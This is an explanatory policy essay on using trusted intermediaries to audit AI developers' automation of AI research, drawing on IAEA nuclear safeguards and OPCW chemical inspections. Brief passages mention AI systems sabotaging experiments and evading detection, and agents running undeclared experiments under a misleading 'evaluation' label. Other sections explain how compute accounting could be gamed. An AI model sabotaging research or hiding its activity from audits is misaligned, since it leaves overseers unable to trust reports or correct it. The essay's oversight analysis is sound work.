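# Trusted third parties for confidential industry data: precedents for auditing AI developers

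## Why checks on AI developers need someone trusted with confidential data

A trusted third party for confidential data is a person or organisation that examines records their owner will not publish and tells others what it finds. Financial auditors do this for investors, who never see a company's ledgers. Nuclear inspectors do it for governments that want to know what another country is doing with its uranium. In 2026 a few AI developers gave outsiders similar access, partly because it had become hard to tell from outside how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI.

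Such an arrangement has three parties. The *data holder* is the state, company or agency that has the secrets. The *intermediary* sees them and reports conclusions without releasing them. The *relying public* is everyone who has to trust those conclusions without seeing the secrets, and can include governments, investors, rival firms or ordinary citizens.

### What the records would show

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of AI research and development, such as choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. It can range from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to a company handing the whole process to teams of AI agents, which are programs that plan and act with little supervision.

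*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop about using AI to build AI, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The concern was that AI that helps build better AI could set off a compounding acceleration of progress inside a company, with few visible effects outside until the resulting systems were deployed. Governments would have less time to react, and the company's own researchers would understand less of what was happening. Participants disagreed widely about how likely this is, and some expected progress to hit a bottleneck and level off. But they broadly agreed that it is possible and that better data from inside the companies would be valuable.

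Public tests can't supply those data. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, measures what a model can do but not how a company uses it. Companies also often use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders may be testing an older model than the one in use inside the company. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

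*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics and rates how sensitive it would be to disclose each one. The table lists seven of them and explains why each could mislead.

| Data | What would suggest more automation | What could mislead | Sensitivity, per Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute (processing power) | More of it goes to the company's own AI agents | Efficiency gains; changes in customer demand | High |
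| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff report that AI shaped the choice of training runs or research priorities | Staff may understate AI's role | High |
| Number and performance of researchers | Fewer people; a wider gap between the strongest and the rest | Funding cycles, the job market, a change of strategy | Moderate to high |
| Capital share of research spending | Compute takes a growing share of the budget | Bigger training runs, chip prices, waste | Moderate |
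| Researchers' time | Hours move from writing code to directing and reviewing AI | A change in company priorities | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Researchers report larger speed-ups | Novelty; rising expectations | Low |
| Benchmark scores | Models do better on research-like tasks | Test questions that leaked into training data | Low |

Capital share is the easiest of these to compute. It is the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. A company that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on its researchers and everything else has a capital share of 80%. If that rises to 90% the next year, agents may have taken over work from people, chips may have become more expensive, or the company may have trained a very large model. The distribution of compute helps distinguish these explanations, because it separates the cost of training models from the cost of running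 finished ones as research assistants. Experiment records help too. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by people with the compute used for those designed mainly by AI, which would give some idea of how much a company's leaders trust the agents' judgement.

Most of this information already exists. Developers track compute closely because it costs so much, personnel departments know the headcount, and accountants could work out the capital share from the books. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than collecting the data. Companies publish plenty of benchmark scores (at the bottom of the table), but in 2024 many stopped disclosing the compute used for their largest training runs.

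For the sensitive items, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide aggregates as the result. Their candidates are compute distribution, capital share, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the research itself, say by sabotaging an experiment. (Aggregates are less safe than they sound when only four or five companies contribute, since each can subtract its own figure from the total.)

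Such records are unlikely to settle the debate about where AI is heading, because most of the metrics measure automation that has already happened. A company could also automate nearly all of its work and still be held back by one task that only people can do, such as setting research direction. If AI then learned to do that task, progress might speed up sharply while the metrics barely changed.

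### Why developers keep the records back

The main reason is that rivals could benefit from the data. A breakdown of compute, for example, would show them how much hardware a company has and how productively it uses it. In November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about the passages missing from METR's assessment of the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply them, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers.

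That second ground has merit, because anyone who thinks AI research is moving too fast has reason to want the methods that speed it up kept secret. But a company could give the same ground for almost any deletion, and readers who can't see the deleted passage can't judge whether removing it was justified.

Other reasons for confidentiality have less to do with competition. A list of what AI agents may do without human approval would help an attacker. Salary records and software that logs what researchers have on their screens raise staff privacy concerns. Competition law also makes it risky for rivals to share such figures directly.

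### Why a company's own figures are not enough

Developers publish summaries, but Toner and colleagues describe outsiders as dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases", and point out that companies have some incentive to share whatever supports a story that attracts investment. Chan and colleagues add that a company might instead understate automation for fear that governments will step in. Because the bias could run either way, and the same company might have both incentives at once, a sceptical reader can't just assume that every figure is too high.

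Definitions are the subtler difficulty. In September, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI made the measurements itself and used its own definition of an intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The phrase "under human direction" is important because, according to the same post, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. In November, OpenAI put the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished by themselves at 46%, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. That average includes 79% success at checking training runs and 25% at complex coding for inference,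 the running of finished models. Someone who took "intern" to mean a system that can be left alone for an afternoon might well say that the goal was still some way off.

To its credit, OpenAI disclosed all of this itself and explained that "researcher" in its figures means any member of the research organisation, including some who manage projects or build infrastructure. Its second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) added sections on how researchers spend their time and on agent use relative to labour costs. But only OpenAI has the logs, so no one else can recalculate the figures using a different definition.

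Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, estimated what this implies for research output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI has sped up nothing else, a standard economic model, in which output grows with each input raised to the power of its share, gives a gain in a researcher's output of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Because research also depends on compute, the gain for the company's research as a whole might be nearer 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times. The eightfold figure may also be too high, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. If it writes 1.83 times as many lines, a figure that Kwa calls sketchy, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times, and the gain per researcher is about two times.

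Kwa's central guess is 2.5 times per researcher. More importantly, a single true number is consistent with very different conclusions, and Kwa thinks Anthropic's internal data could resolve at least part of the doubt.

A company can also choose which number to publish. A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, might truthfully announce that people still launch 80% of its experiments, as they did a year ago. People launched 800 of 1,000 experiments in both years, and agents launched the other 200. But this count gives a ten-minute test the same weight as a month-long training run. The agents' experiments used 5% of the chip-hours last year and 60% this year. An outsider could work this out in an afternoon from the raw job log of Larkfield's computing cluster, which lists every job with the account that launched it and the chip-hours it used. The announcement alone would give them no reason to suspect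 it.

Larkfield won't publish the log because it names every experiment the company has tried. An intermediary could read it on the premises, recompute the share, and report "60%", or just "more than half", without revealing the experiments' names.

### Two kinds of trust, and a gap that neither closes

This only works if Larkfield trusts the intermediary not to leak its confidential data and the public trusts the intermediary not to make Larkfield look better than it is.

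Developers have reason to fear leaks. An intermediary that serves several rival developers is a tempting target because it holds secrets from all of them. METR's *Updates* for August 2026 disclose two security incidents that year. Attackers stole an access key for public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive, but a cautious company lawyer would want to know the basis for that belief.

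Even an honest intermediary has reasons to phrase its findings gently, without being asked, if it depends on a company for access, money or permission to publish. The two kinds of trust conflict here, because much of what reassures the data holder worries everyone else. The clearest example is a redaction right, a data holder's contractual power to remove passages from the intermediary's report before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used this power on a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

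Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons committee, replied the same day that a reason to withhold material from publication is not a reason to withhold it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. That seems right, but a committee that received the copy would become a second intermediary rather than part of the public that relies on one. Anthropic would have to ask whether the committee's members could keep the material confidential, as it presumably asked of METR.

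Even an intermediary that everybody trusts can get the answer wrong. Suppose Larkfield also rents a second cluster from a cloud provider, and the intermediary never receives that cluster's log. The intermediary's result will be false even though every line in the first log is genuine and the arithmetic is correct. This is the *completeness problem*, the difficulty of knowing whether the intermediary has been shown all the data. An omission is in one respect worse than a forgery, because a forged record can at least be examined. To find an omission, the intermediary has to look for evidence the data holder did not point to, such as cloud invoices, electricity bills, or an engineer's mention of a project that appears in no file.

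A company acting in good faith can also supply incomplete data. OpenAI acknowledges that its counts miss some agent use because the tools change so quickly, and a company can't hand over data it never logged. Chan and colleagues note that an AI system that tries to subvert research may also try to evade detection, so the company's own tally of incidents could be far too low. The intermediary could partly remedy these problems by collecting some of the data itself, for instance by running the staff survey under a standard protocol.

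Older institutions have dealt with these difficulties for decades, but their practical terms differ considerably. The most basic difference is probably what gives the intermediary its right of access. A treaty or statute can compel a reluctant host to grant access, whereas a voluntary contract lasts only as long as the company wants it to. The risk that the intermediary will flatter the data holder depends heavily on who chooses and pays the intermediary. A data holder will care more about what happens to the people responsible for a leak, who might face prison or only some embarrassment. Institutions also differ in who decides what gets published and who checks the intermediary, since the public relies on its work but can't see the data needed to check it.

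It is also unclear what happens after a bad finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish that opinion but had no authority to make anyone act on it.

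## Nuclear safeguards inspectors of the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the older institution that people most often propose copying for AI. It is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna and dating from 1957. Its inspectors check that countries which have given up nuclear weapons aren't secretly making them with uranium or plutonium taken from their power stations and fuel plants. These checks are called *safeguards*. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year, across more than 1,300 facilities. The inspected state holds the data, and those who rely on the inspectors' findings are mostly other states, some of which would like to see the data themselves.

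### What a state signs

The inspectors' rights come from three layers of text. The broadest rights are in the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, which gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for safeguarded material, and to anyone whose job involves it. But these rights apply only as far as the agreement with a particular state makes them relevant.

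A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA contains most of the working rules. The template for these agreements is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153. States can also choose to sign a later supplement, the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540).

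IAEA safeguards start with a declaration by the state. Under INFCIRC/153, the state keeps national accounts of its nuclear material, sends the agency an opening inventory, and then reports each month's changes within 30 days of the month's end. It divides its plants into "material balance areas", each with boundaries where material can be measured as it enters or leaves. Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's own records and take independent measurements. They usually give a day's or a week's notice, although they can make some visits unannounced. On routine visits they can go only to agreed "strategic points".

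The time IAEA inspectors may spend at each plant is capped. For a plant that handles plutonium, the limit is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput in kilograms. At 8,000 kg, the limit is about 2,700 days, or nearly nine people working full time. An ordinary power reactor gets at most 50 days a year.

The Additional Protocol extends the declaration to things that contain no nuclear material. The state has to describe its fuel-related research, the use of every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines, its exports of specialised equipment and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can ask to see any place on a site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there, and can ask to take environmental samples at any location they name. They can't make these requests mechanically, and where something looks inconsistent,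 they normally have to let the state explain before they request access. The state can also ask for managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect its secrets. Chemical inspectors have taken this practice further in private plants.

### The plutonium balance

Material accounting is a stocktake. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives a formula that amounts to this:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

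In a store of intact fuel rods, the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero, because the rods can be counted. In a plant that dissolves or grinds the material, it is rarely zero, because every term in the formula is a measurement with some error and some of the plutonium sticks to the equipment.

A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, might start the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg, ship 7,950 kg and find 470 kg at the end, leaving 80 kg unaccounted for. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount that could make a bomb, is 8 kg, so enough for ten bombs seems to be missing. But the expected standard error of measurement at such plants is about 1%, and 1% of 8,000 kg is also 80 kg. Even if no plutonium were missing, measurement error would produce a shortfall at least this large about one year in six.

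Someone would have to take about 263 kg before inspectors could reliably detect the loss from the accounts. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they must set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard errors. For a 95% chance of triggering the alarm, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard errors higher, or 3.29 in total, and each standard error is 80 kg. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that Marvin Miller of MIT did this calculation in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant and got 246 kg, over thirty significant quantities. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of plutonium fuel, found fifteen years later that the agency's expected error was still 1%.

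Taking stock more often makes sudden losses easier to detect. If a plant did so every week, only about 154 kg would pass through between stocktakes, and the error would be about 1.5 kg, well below a loss of 8 kg. But a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, which would leave little time for production. Operators can instead estimate what is in the pipes while the plant runs, but any errors in those estimates carry into the balance. Even with weekly balances, a thief who took 200 grams a week would have 8 kg after forty weeks without coming close to triggering the alarm.

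Since the arithmetic is this weak on its own, inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container or a door, and electronic seals log every opening. This preserves what the agency calls "continuity of knowledge", which means that inspectors needn't measure a container again if they know it has stayed shut since they last measured it. If a seal is broken, inspectors measure the contents again, because people sometimes break seals by accident and a broken one doesn't prove theft.

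A thief can also falsify the records so that the books balance. The only way to catch this is to measure the containers themselves, which inspectors choose at random. Suppose there are N containers and the thief must have tampered with at least D of them. To keep the chance of missing every bad one down to β, inspectors have to check

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

containers, assuming that their instruments always recognise a bad one. With 200 containers of 2 kg each, a thief needs to empty four to get 8 kg, and a 95% chance of catching at least one takes 106 checks, more than half the store.

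Material is harder to account for in real plants than in the formulas. At a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. Most of it was probably powder stuck inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. But Lyman recounts that the instrument used to measure this powder had an error of about 15%, or 10 kg, so the agency couldn't rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb had been removed. It wanted the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator resisted until an advocacy group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and in late 1996 announced that the unaccounted-for amount was below 10 kg.

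At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium for eight months before anyone noticed. The nuclear material accountants detected the loss before the safety staff did.

### Who sees the results

States accept inspection partly because the IAEA discloses so little of what it learns. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency may share this information only with staff who need it and with the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee its work. It may publish even summary figures on a country's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states concerned consent. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, the state can keep the design documents in the country, where inspectors read them. The public mostly sees a yearly statement of conclusions, without the plant data behind them.

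Under the Statute, staff may not disclose industrial secrets or take instructions from any government. The Additional Protocol also requires the agency to have Board-approved procedures for breaches of confidentiality. But staff have legal immunity for their official work, so a state that suspects a leak will mostly have to complain to the agency itself.

A state has little financial influence over its own inspection, because members share the agency's costs on a scale modelled on United Nations dues and no country hires its own inspectors. A state can, however, reject individual inspectors. INFCIRC/153 requires the state's consent to each one, with an answer due within 30 days, while the Additional Protocol treats three months without a reply as acceptance. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the Board can consider the matter.

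There are decent reasons to let a government reject individual inspectors, since it might suspect that one is a spy. An AI company might similarly object to an assessor who was about to join a competitor. But in September 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group working there. It is hard to see this as anything but a way to weaken the inspections while formally allowing them. An AI company with the same right could reject the few assessors who understood its training systems and accept everyone else. An AI contract that includes the veto should therefore also include an appeal.

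When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the agency's Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that there was a breach, it calls on the state to fix it and informs all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The state hears the results and gets a chance to explain, but it has no redaction right like the one Anthropic used on METR's assessment.

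Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can act without proof of a diversion if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that none has happened. This is probably the clause most worth copying for AI. If an intermediary can report only what it has established, a company can avoid an adverse finding by withholding the relevant records. Letting the intermediary also report what it could not verify, and which records it asked for, would give the company a reason to hand them over.

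### What nobody declared

This accounting covers only material that a state has declared, so a state can pass inspections while hiding other nuclear work, as Iraq did. Iraq had a safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that weren't on the inspectors' route.

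This is the same completeness problem that Larkfield's second cluster posed. The inspectors reached a badly wrong conclusion about the country, although their sums were right. They had a formal remedy, because INFCIRC/153 allows a "special inspection" when the state's information isn't adequate. But access to extra locations needs the state's agreement or a decision by the Board, and inspectors who see only the declared material will rarely have grounds to ask for it.

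The Board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997. According to an IAEA booklet on the strengthened system, the Protocol was meant to let the agency give credible assurance that undeclared material and activities were absent, as well as that declared material was in place. Inspectors rely heavily on environmental sampling. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for microscopic particles whose isotopes show what kind of nuclear work has gone on nearby. A state can empty a room overnight, but removing these particles is much harder. Even so, Lyman notes that the agency's own head of safeguards has conceded that the Protocol can't ensure every hidden site is found.

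In North Korea the inspectors did catch the omission. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Some plutonium decays into americium over time, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was separated. The agency's samples pointed to several operations over several years. The United States also supplied satellite photographs of two sites that looked like undeclared waste stores. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the Board referred the case to the Security Council. The inspectors never carried out the special inspection, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

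The IAEA's detective work in North Korea was excellent. Inspectors compared two records of the same events, the state's ledger and the chemistry of its waste, which the state could not easily make agree. An AI intermediary could use the same method by comparing a company's job log with its cloud provider's invoices. But North Korea could refuse the next step and accept the consequences, and a company with a voluntary contract would face far milder consequences for refusing.

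### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran's cooperation with inspectors has varied with its politics. According to a 2023 IAEA report, Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, resumed in January 2016 as part of a nuclear deal with six powers, and stopped in February 2021. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

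Iranian officials accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of bias and of preparing the ground for the attack. Iranian media also claimed that the agency had passed the names of nuclear scientists to Israel. In early July a new law suspended cooperation, and the inspectors left the country. Some returned in August. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps to restore fuller inspections, but Iran dropped the agreement in November after another critical vote by the Board.

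By then the agency had lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 264 kg of the isotope uranium-235, or ten significant quantities at 25 kg each. The second war, which began on 28 February 2026, probably made the count harder to rebuild. This kind of accounting uses each period's closing stock as the next period's opening stock, so after a gap in the records inspectors need to find and measure everything again.

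Outsiders have no good way to judge the accusation about leaks, because the files that might refute it are confidential too. An AI intermediary could face the same problem the first time a company's method turned up at a rival. A log of who opened which file would help if a separate body could check it.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, drew a different lesson in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written during the bombing. He argued that no one really doubted the agency's main conclusions about Iran, and that this had not prevented a war. That seems right about the governments that relied on the agency, but Iran had much less confidence in it and controlled inspectors' access to its sites.

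### A balance for chips

Computing chips are an AI company's closest equivalent to plutonium, because large-scale AI development needs them, they are physical, and they come from very few suppliers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. An intermediary could therefore try to account for a company's compute the way inspectors account for plutonium.

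Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, declares 100,000 chips. Over 90 days they provide 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours. Hours can't be stored, so there is no opening or closing stock, and every chip-hour should appear in the records as a job, idle time or a repair. If the records account for 205 million, the gap is 11 million chip-hours. If the standard error is 2% of the total, or 4.3 million, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors.

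The *Safeguards Glossary* mentions alarms at two or at three standard errors. Larkfield's gap of 2.5 standard errors would trigger the first but not the second. The choice of threshold depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. If five honest companies each closed a balance every quarter, the lower threshold would give about one false alarm a year and the higher one about one in eighteen years. A gap of 2.5 would arise by chance only about once in ninety balances, so the sensible response is to ask Larkfield for an explanation but not yet accuse it of anything.

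Waiting might also help, depending on where the error comes from. Suppose 11 million hours go missing in each of four quarters, 44 million in all. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the standard error of the total only doubles, to 8.6 million, and the gap grows to about 5 standard errors. If the error is the same each time, say because someone keeps miscounting the broken chips, it quadruples along with the gap, and the intermediary learns nothing from the extra quarters.

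A gap of 5% could hide a training run as large as those behind the most powerful systems of 2024. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts such runs at about 10^25 operations. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, the gap's 11 million chip-hours come to about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. The smallest loss that this balance could reliably detect, 3.29 standard errors, is larger still, at 14 million chip-hours. As at Rokkasho, the amount that could go missing without being reliably detected grows with the size of the facility.

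Checking that the declared chips exist is easier. If Larkfield's chips are in 12,500 servers, with eight chips in each, and it has secretly moved 1,000 chips elsewhere, at least 125 servers must be missing or fake. By the agency's sampling formula, checking 297 servers at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that is missing or fake. A small team could probably do that in a few days.

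A closed balance can give the intermediary some confidence that the job log covers the whole cluster, but it can't show what the computation was for, which is most of the question for AI R&D automation. If Larkfield's agents spent a month running their own experiments under the label "evaluation", the hours would still add up. Meters on the hardware wouldn't help with this either, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that power and bandwidth readings can't reveal what was being computed. Someone still has to read the log and talk to the people who wrote the labels.

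"Idle" is an especially convenient label for a developer that wants to hide how it uses its chips. Similarly, a nuclear plant operator can use unverified entries for waste or losses to bring the figure for unaccounted-for material to whatever value looks best. Power readings would be useful for checking the label, because a chip that is working hard draws more electricity than an idle one.

Some hours may belong to customers whose work is classified, and INFCIRC/153 has a workable precedent for handling them. A state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as a submarine reactor, without revealing classified details, but it must keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. An AI company could similarly declare how many hours it spent on government work without disclosing what the work was.

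The accounts can also miss chips that nobody declared. If Larkfield leaves its rented cluster off the list, neither the cluster's hours nor its jobs appear, and the accounts still balance, as Iraq's did. Wasil and colleagues describe ways for governments to find hidden data centres, including electricity use, customs records, payments, whistleblowers and satellite images of waste heat. They also describe how to evade each method, such as by putting the data centre inside a power station. A company that merely wants to look good is unlikely to go that far. For most companies, it may be enough to compare the declaration with the sales records of chip makers and cloud providers, much as the IAEA compares one plant's reported shipments with the next plant's reported receipts. A voluntary contract with only the AI company wouldn't give the intermediary those records.

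### An "IAEA for AI"?

The slogan covers several proposals. In Brundage's version, an international body would know where the largest data centres are, inspect them, and audit the systems inside against agreed safety and security standards. Brundage thinks the supply of chips is easier to watch than the nuclear supply chain because it depends so heavily on two companies, the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

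*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines whether each of 24 IAEA tools has an AI counterpart, and discusses three in full. It rates a shared database of public information about AI development as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers beyond what the law requires is rated medium. A confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre is rated low, because it needs an authority that can demand it.

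The ranking is a sensible guide to what could start soon. But the easiest tool doesn't need a trusted intermediary, because it uses only public data, and a compute balance depends on the hardest tool. Krawec's more useful point may be that the agency compares what the state reports, what inspectors find and what is publicly known, so a false statement has to pass more than one check.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties nearly always inspect each other, and institutional inspectors like the IAEA's account for only 4.9% of cases. In treaties among many countries, the share is 47.4%. They read this as strong precedent for using an institution in any multilateral AI treaty. The precedent is decent, but 47.4% is less than half, and the count covers what governments agreed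 to, which may differ from what worked. The argument for institutional inspectors is simpler for companies, since no developer will let a rival's engineers read its job logs.

The same paper identifies two limits to the comparison. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company might earn $500,000 to $3 million. An intermediary on public-sector pay would risk losing the staff it trains to the companies they inspect. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant rewriting.

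A larger difference is that safeguards rest on a bargain between states. A country accepts inspectors partly because its neighbours do too. But the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty need not accept comprehensive safeguards, and they open only the facilities they choose. Inspectors therefore work mostly in countries that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons. Audits of AI R&D automation would instead have to start with the most advanced companies, which have the most to hide from one another. A government could compel these companies by law, but a treaty alone would not create a contract between an inspector and a private company.

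Even full cooperation might not be enough. Lyman reports that the developers of Rokkasho's safeguards called open cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator the most important factor in their success. Lyman responds that the cases of most concern are those in which such cooperation is absent. The agency also shares a laboratory at Rokkasho with the operator to save money. An assessor who runs queries on an AI company's machines, using the company's tools, is in much the same position.

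Nobody has worked out how the analogy applies to timing. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because turning it into bomb components takes one to three weeks, depending on its form. Uranium that needs further enrichment takes months, so the goal there is a year. Brundage suggests that some dangerous changes in AI, such as disabling a safety feature that slows down automated research, might take hours or even seconds, while others might take months. A compute balance every 90 days would be frequent enough for the slow changes but not for the fast ones.

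## Chemical weapons inspectors in private plants

Most of the plants that chemical weapons inspectors visit belong to private companies, so they resemble AI developers more closely than a state's reprocessing plant does. A pesticide maker usually has only trade secrets to hide from the inspectors. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an intergovernmental body in The Hague that administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It binds states, which must then bind their companies by law. In Britain, a company that denies the inspectors sufficient access can face prosecution under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996.

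### From declaration to visit

Companies tell a national authority which relevant chemicals they make or use, and the authority declares this to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, the deadline for declaring past production is 90 days after the end of the calendar year, so the OPCW may first learn of a batch made in January some fifteen months later. Chemical plants probably change slowly enough for this delay to be acceptable, but AI companies may change too fast. At Larkfield, agents took over most of the experimental computing within a year.

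Whether inspectors can visit a declared plant depends on what it makes and how much. The table below gives the rules from *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the UK National Authority's guide for British companies, with example chemicals added.

| Category | Example | Inspectors can visit if the plant handles | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons with little or no other use | Sarin | Any declared production | 24 hours | No limit |
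| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Phosgene, used in plastics | More than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | More than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

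The last category is there because such plants might be able to switch to making something toxic.

The OPCW uses an algorithm to pick sites, taking into account the risk suggested by a plant's declaration and the time since its last inspection. It usually carried out 241 industry inspections a year until the pandemic. It planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025, including 130 at plants in the last category, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that it met its target in 2024. An AI intermediary could similarly use an algorithm to choose which weeks of a job log to examine, so that the company couldn't tidy up just those weeks beforehand.

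Two to four inspectors usually come, and government officials escort them throughout. They know little about the plant in advance, so the company starts with a briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors then walk round the production lines, control rooms, laboratories and warehouses. They also look at the first-aid room and the air filters, presumably because a plant that handled nerve agents would need unusual medicines and ventilation. Finally, they compare purchases, stocks, sales and waste with the declared output, much as nuclear inspectors draw up a balance for plutonium.

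Small mismatches are common, and the company usually just corrects its next declaration. The serious finding is an "uncertainty", which inspectors can record if a company lacks or withholds records they need, or denies them access to buildings they need to see. An uncertainty suggests to every other member state that the country may be breaking the treaty, and in Britain the company can face prosecution. The finding resembles the nuclear inspectors' "not able to verify", but it also has consequences for the company itself, as an AI version would need to.

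Routine visits can't find a plant that nobody declared, and the OPCW's science advisers found that states were inconsistent about declaring organic chemical plants. Their *Final Report of SAB TWG on Verification as presented to SAB* suggested visiting national authorities to see how they collect the data.

Any member state with serious suspicions about another can request a challenge inspection at any site there, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice. According to the UK National Authority, no state has yet requested one. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. An AI intermediary should probably be able to investigate a suspected omission without waiting for a government or a rival to make an accusation.

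### What a company may cover up

The treaty lets companies protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and this is where managed access is most developed. A company can clear papers from an office, cover equipment, log off its computers, or admit only some of the inspectors to a sensitive area. Under "random selective access", the inspectors might choose a few filing cabinets to look at instead of seeing them all. If two out of twenty cabinets contain incriminating papers, inspectors who open five at random have a 45% chance of finding at least one of them, and the company keeps the other fifteen cabinets private.

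The company still has to show that it is complying. The UK guide warns that routine use of these methods will arouse suspicion and lead to more questions. That seems a good rule to copy, because an AI company's lawyers would probably conceal everything by default if doing so had no consequences.

For some plants, the OPCW and the state settle the details of inspections beforehand in a facility agreement. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) requires these agreements to specify which areas inspectors may enter, what records they may read and how sampling will work. Some sensitive papers never leave the plant, which keeps them locked up for the next inspection.

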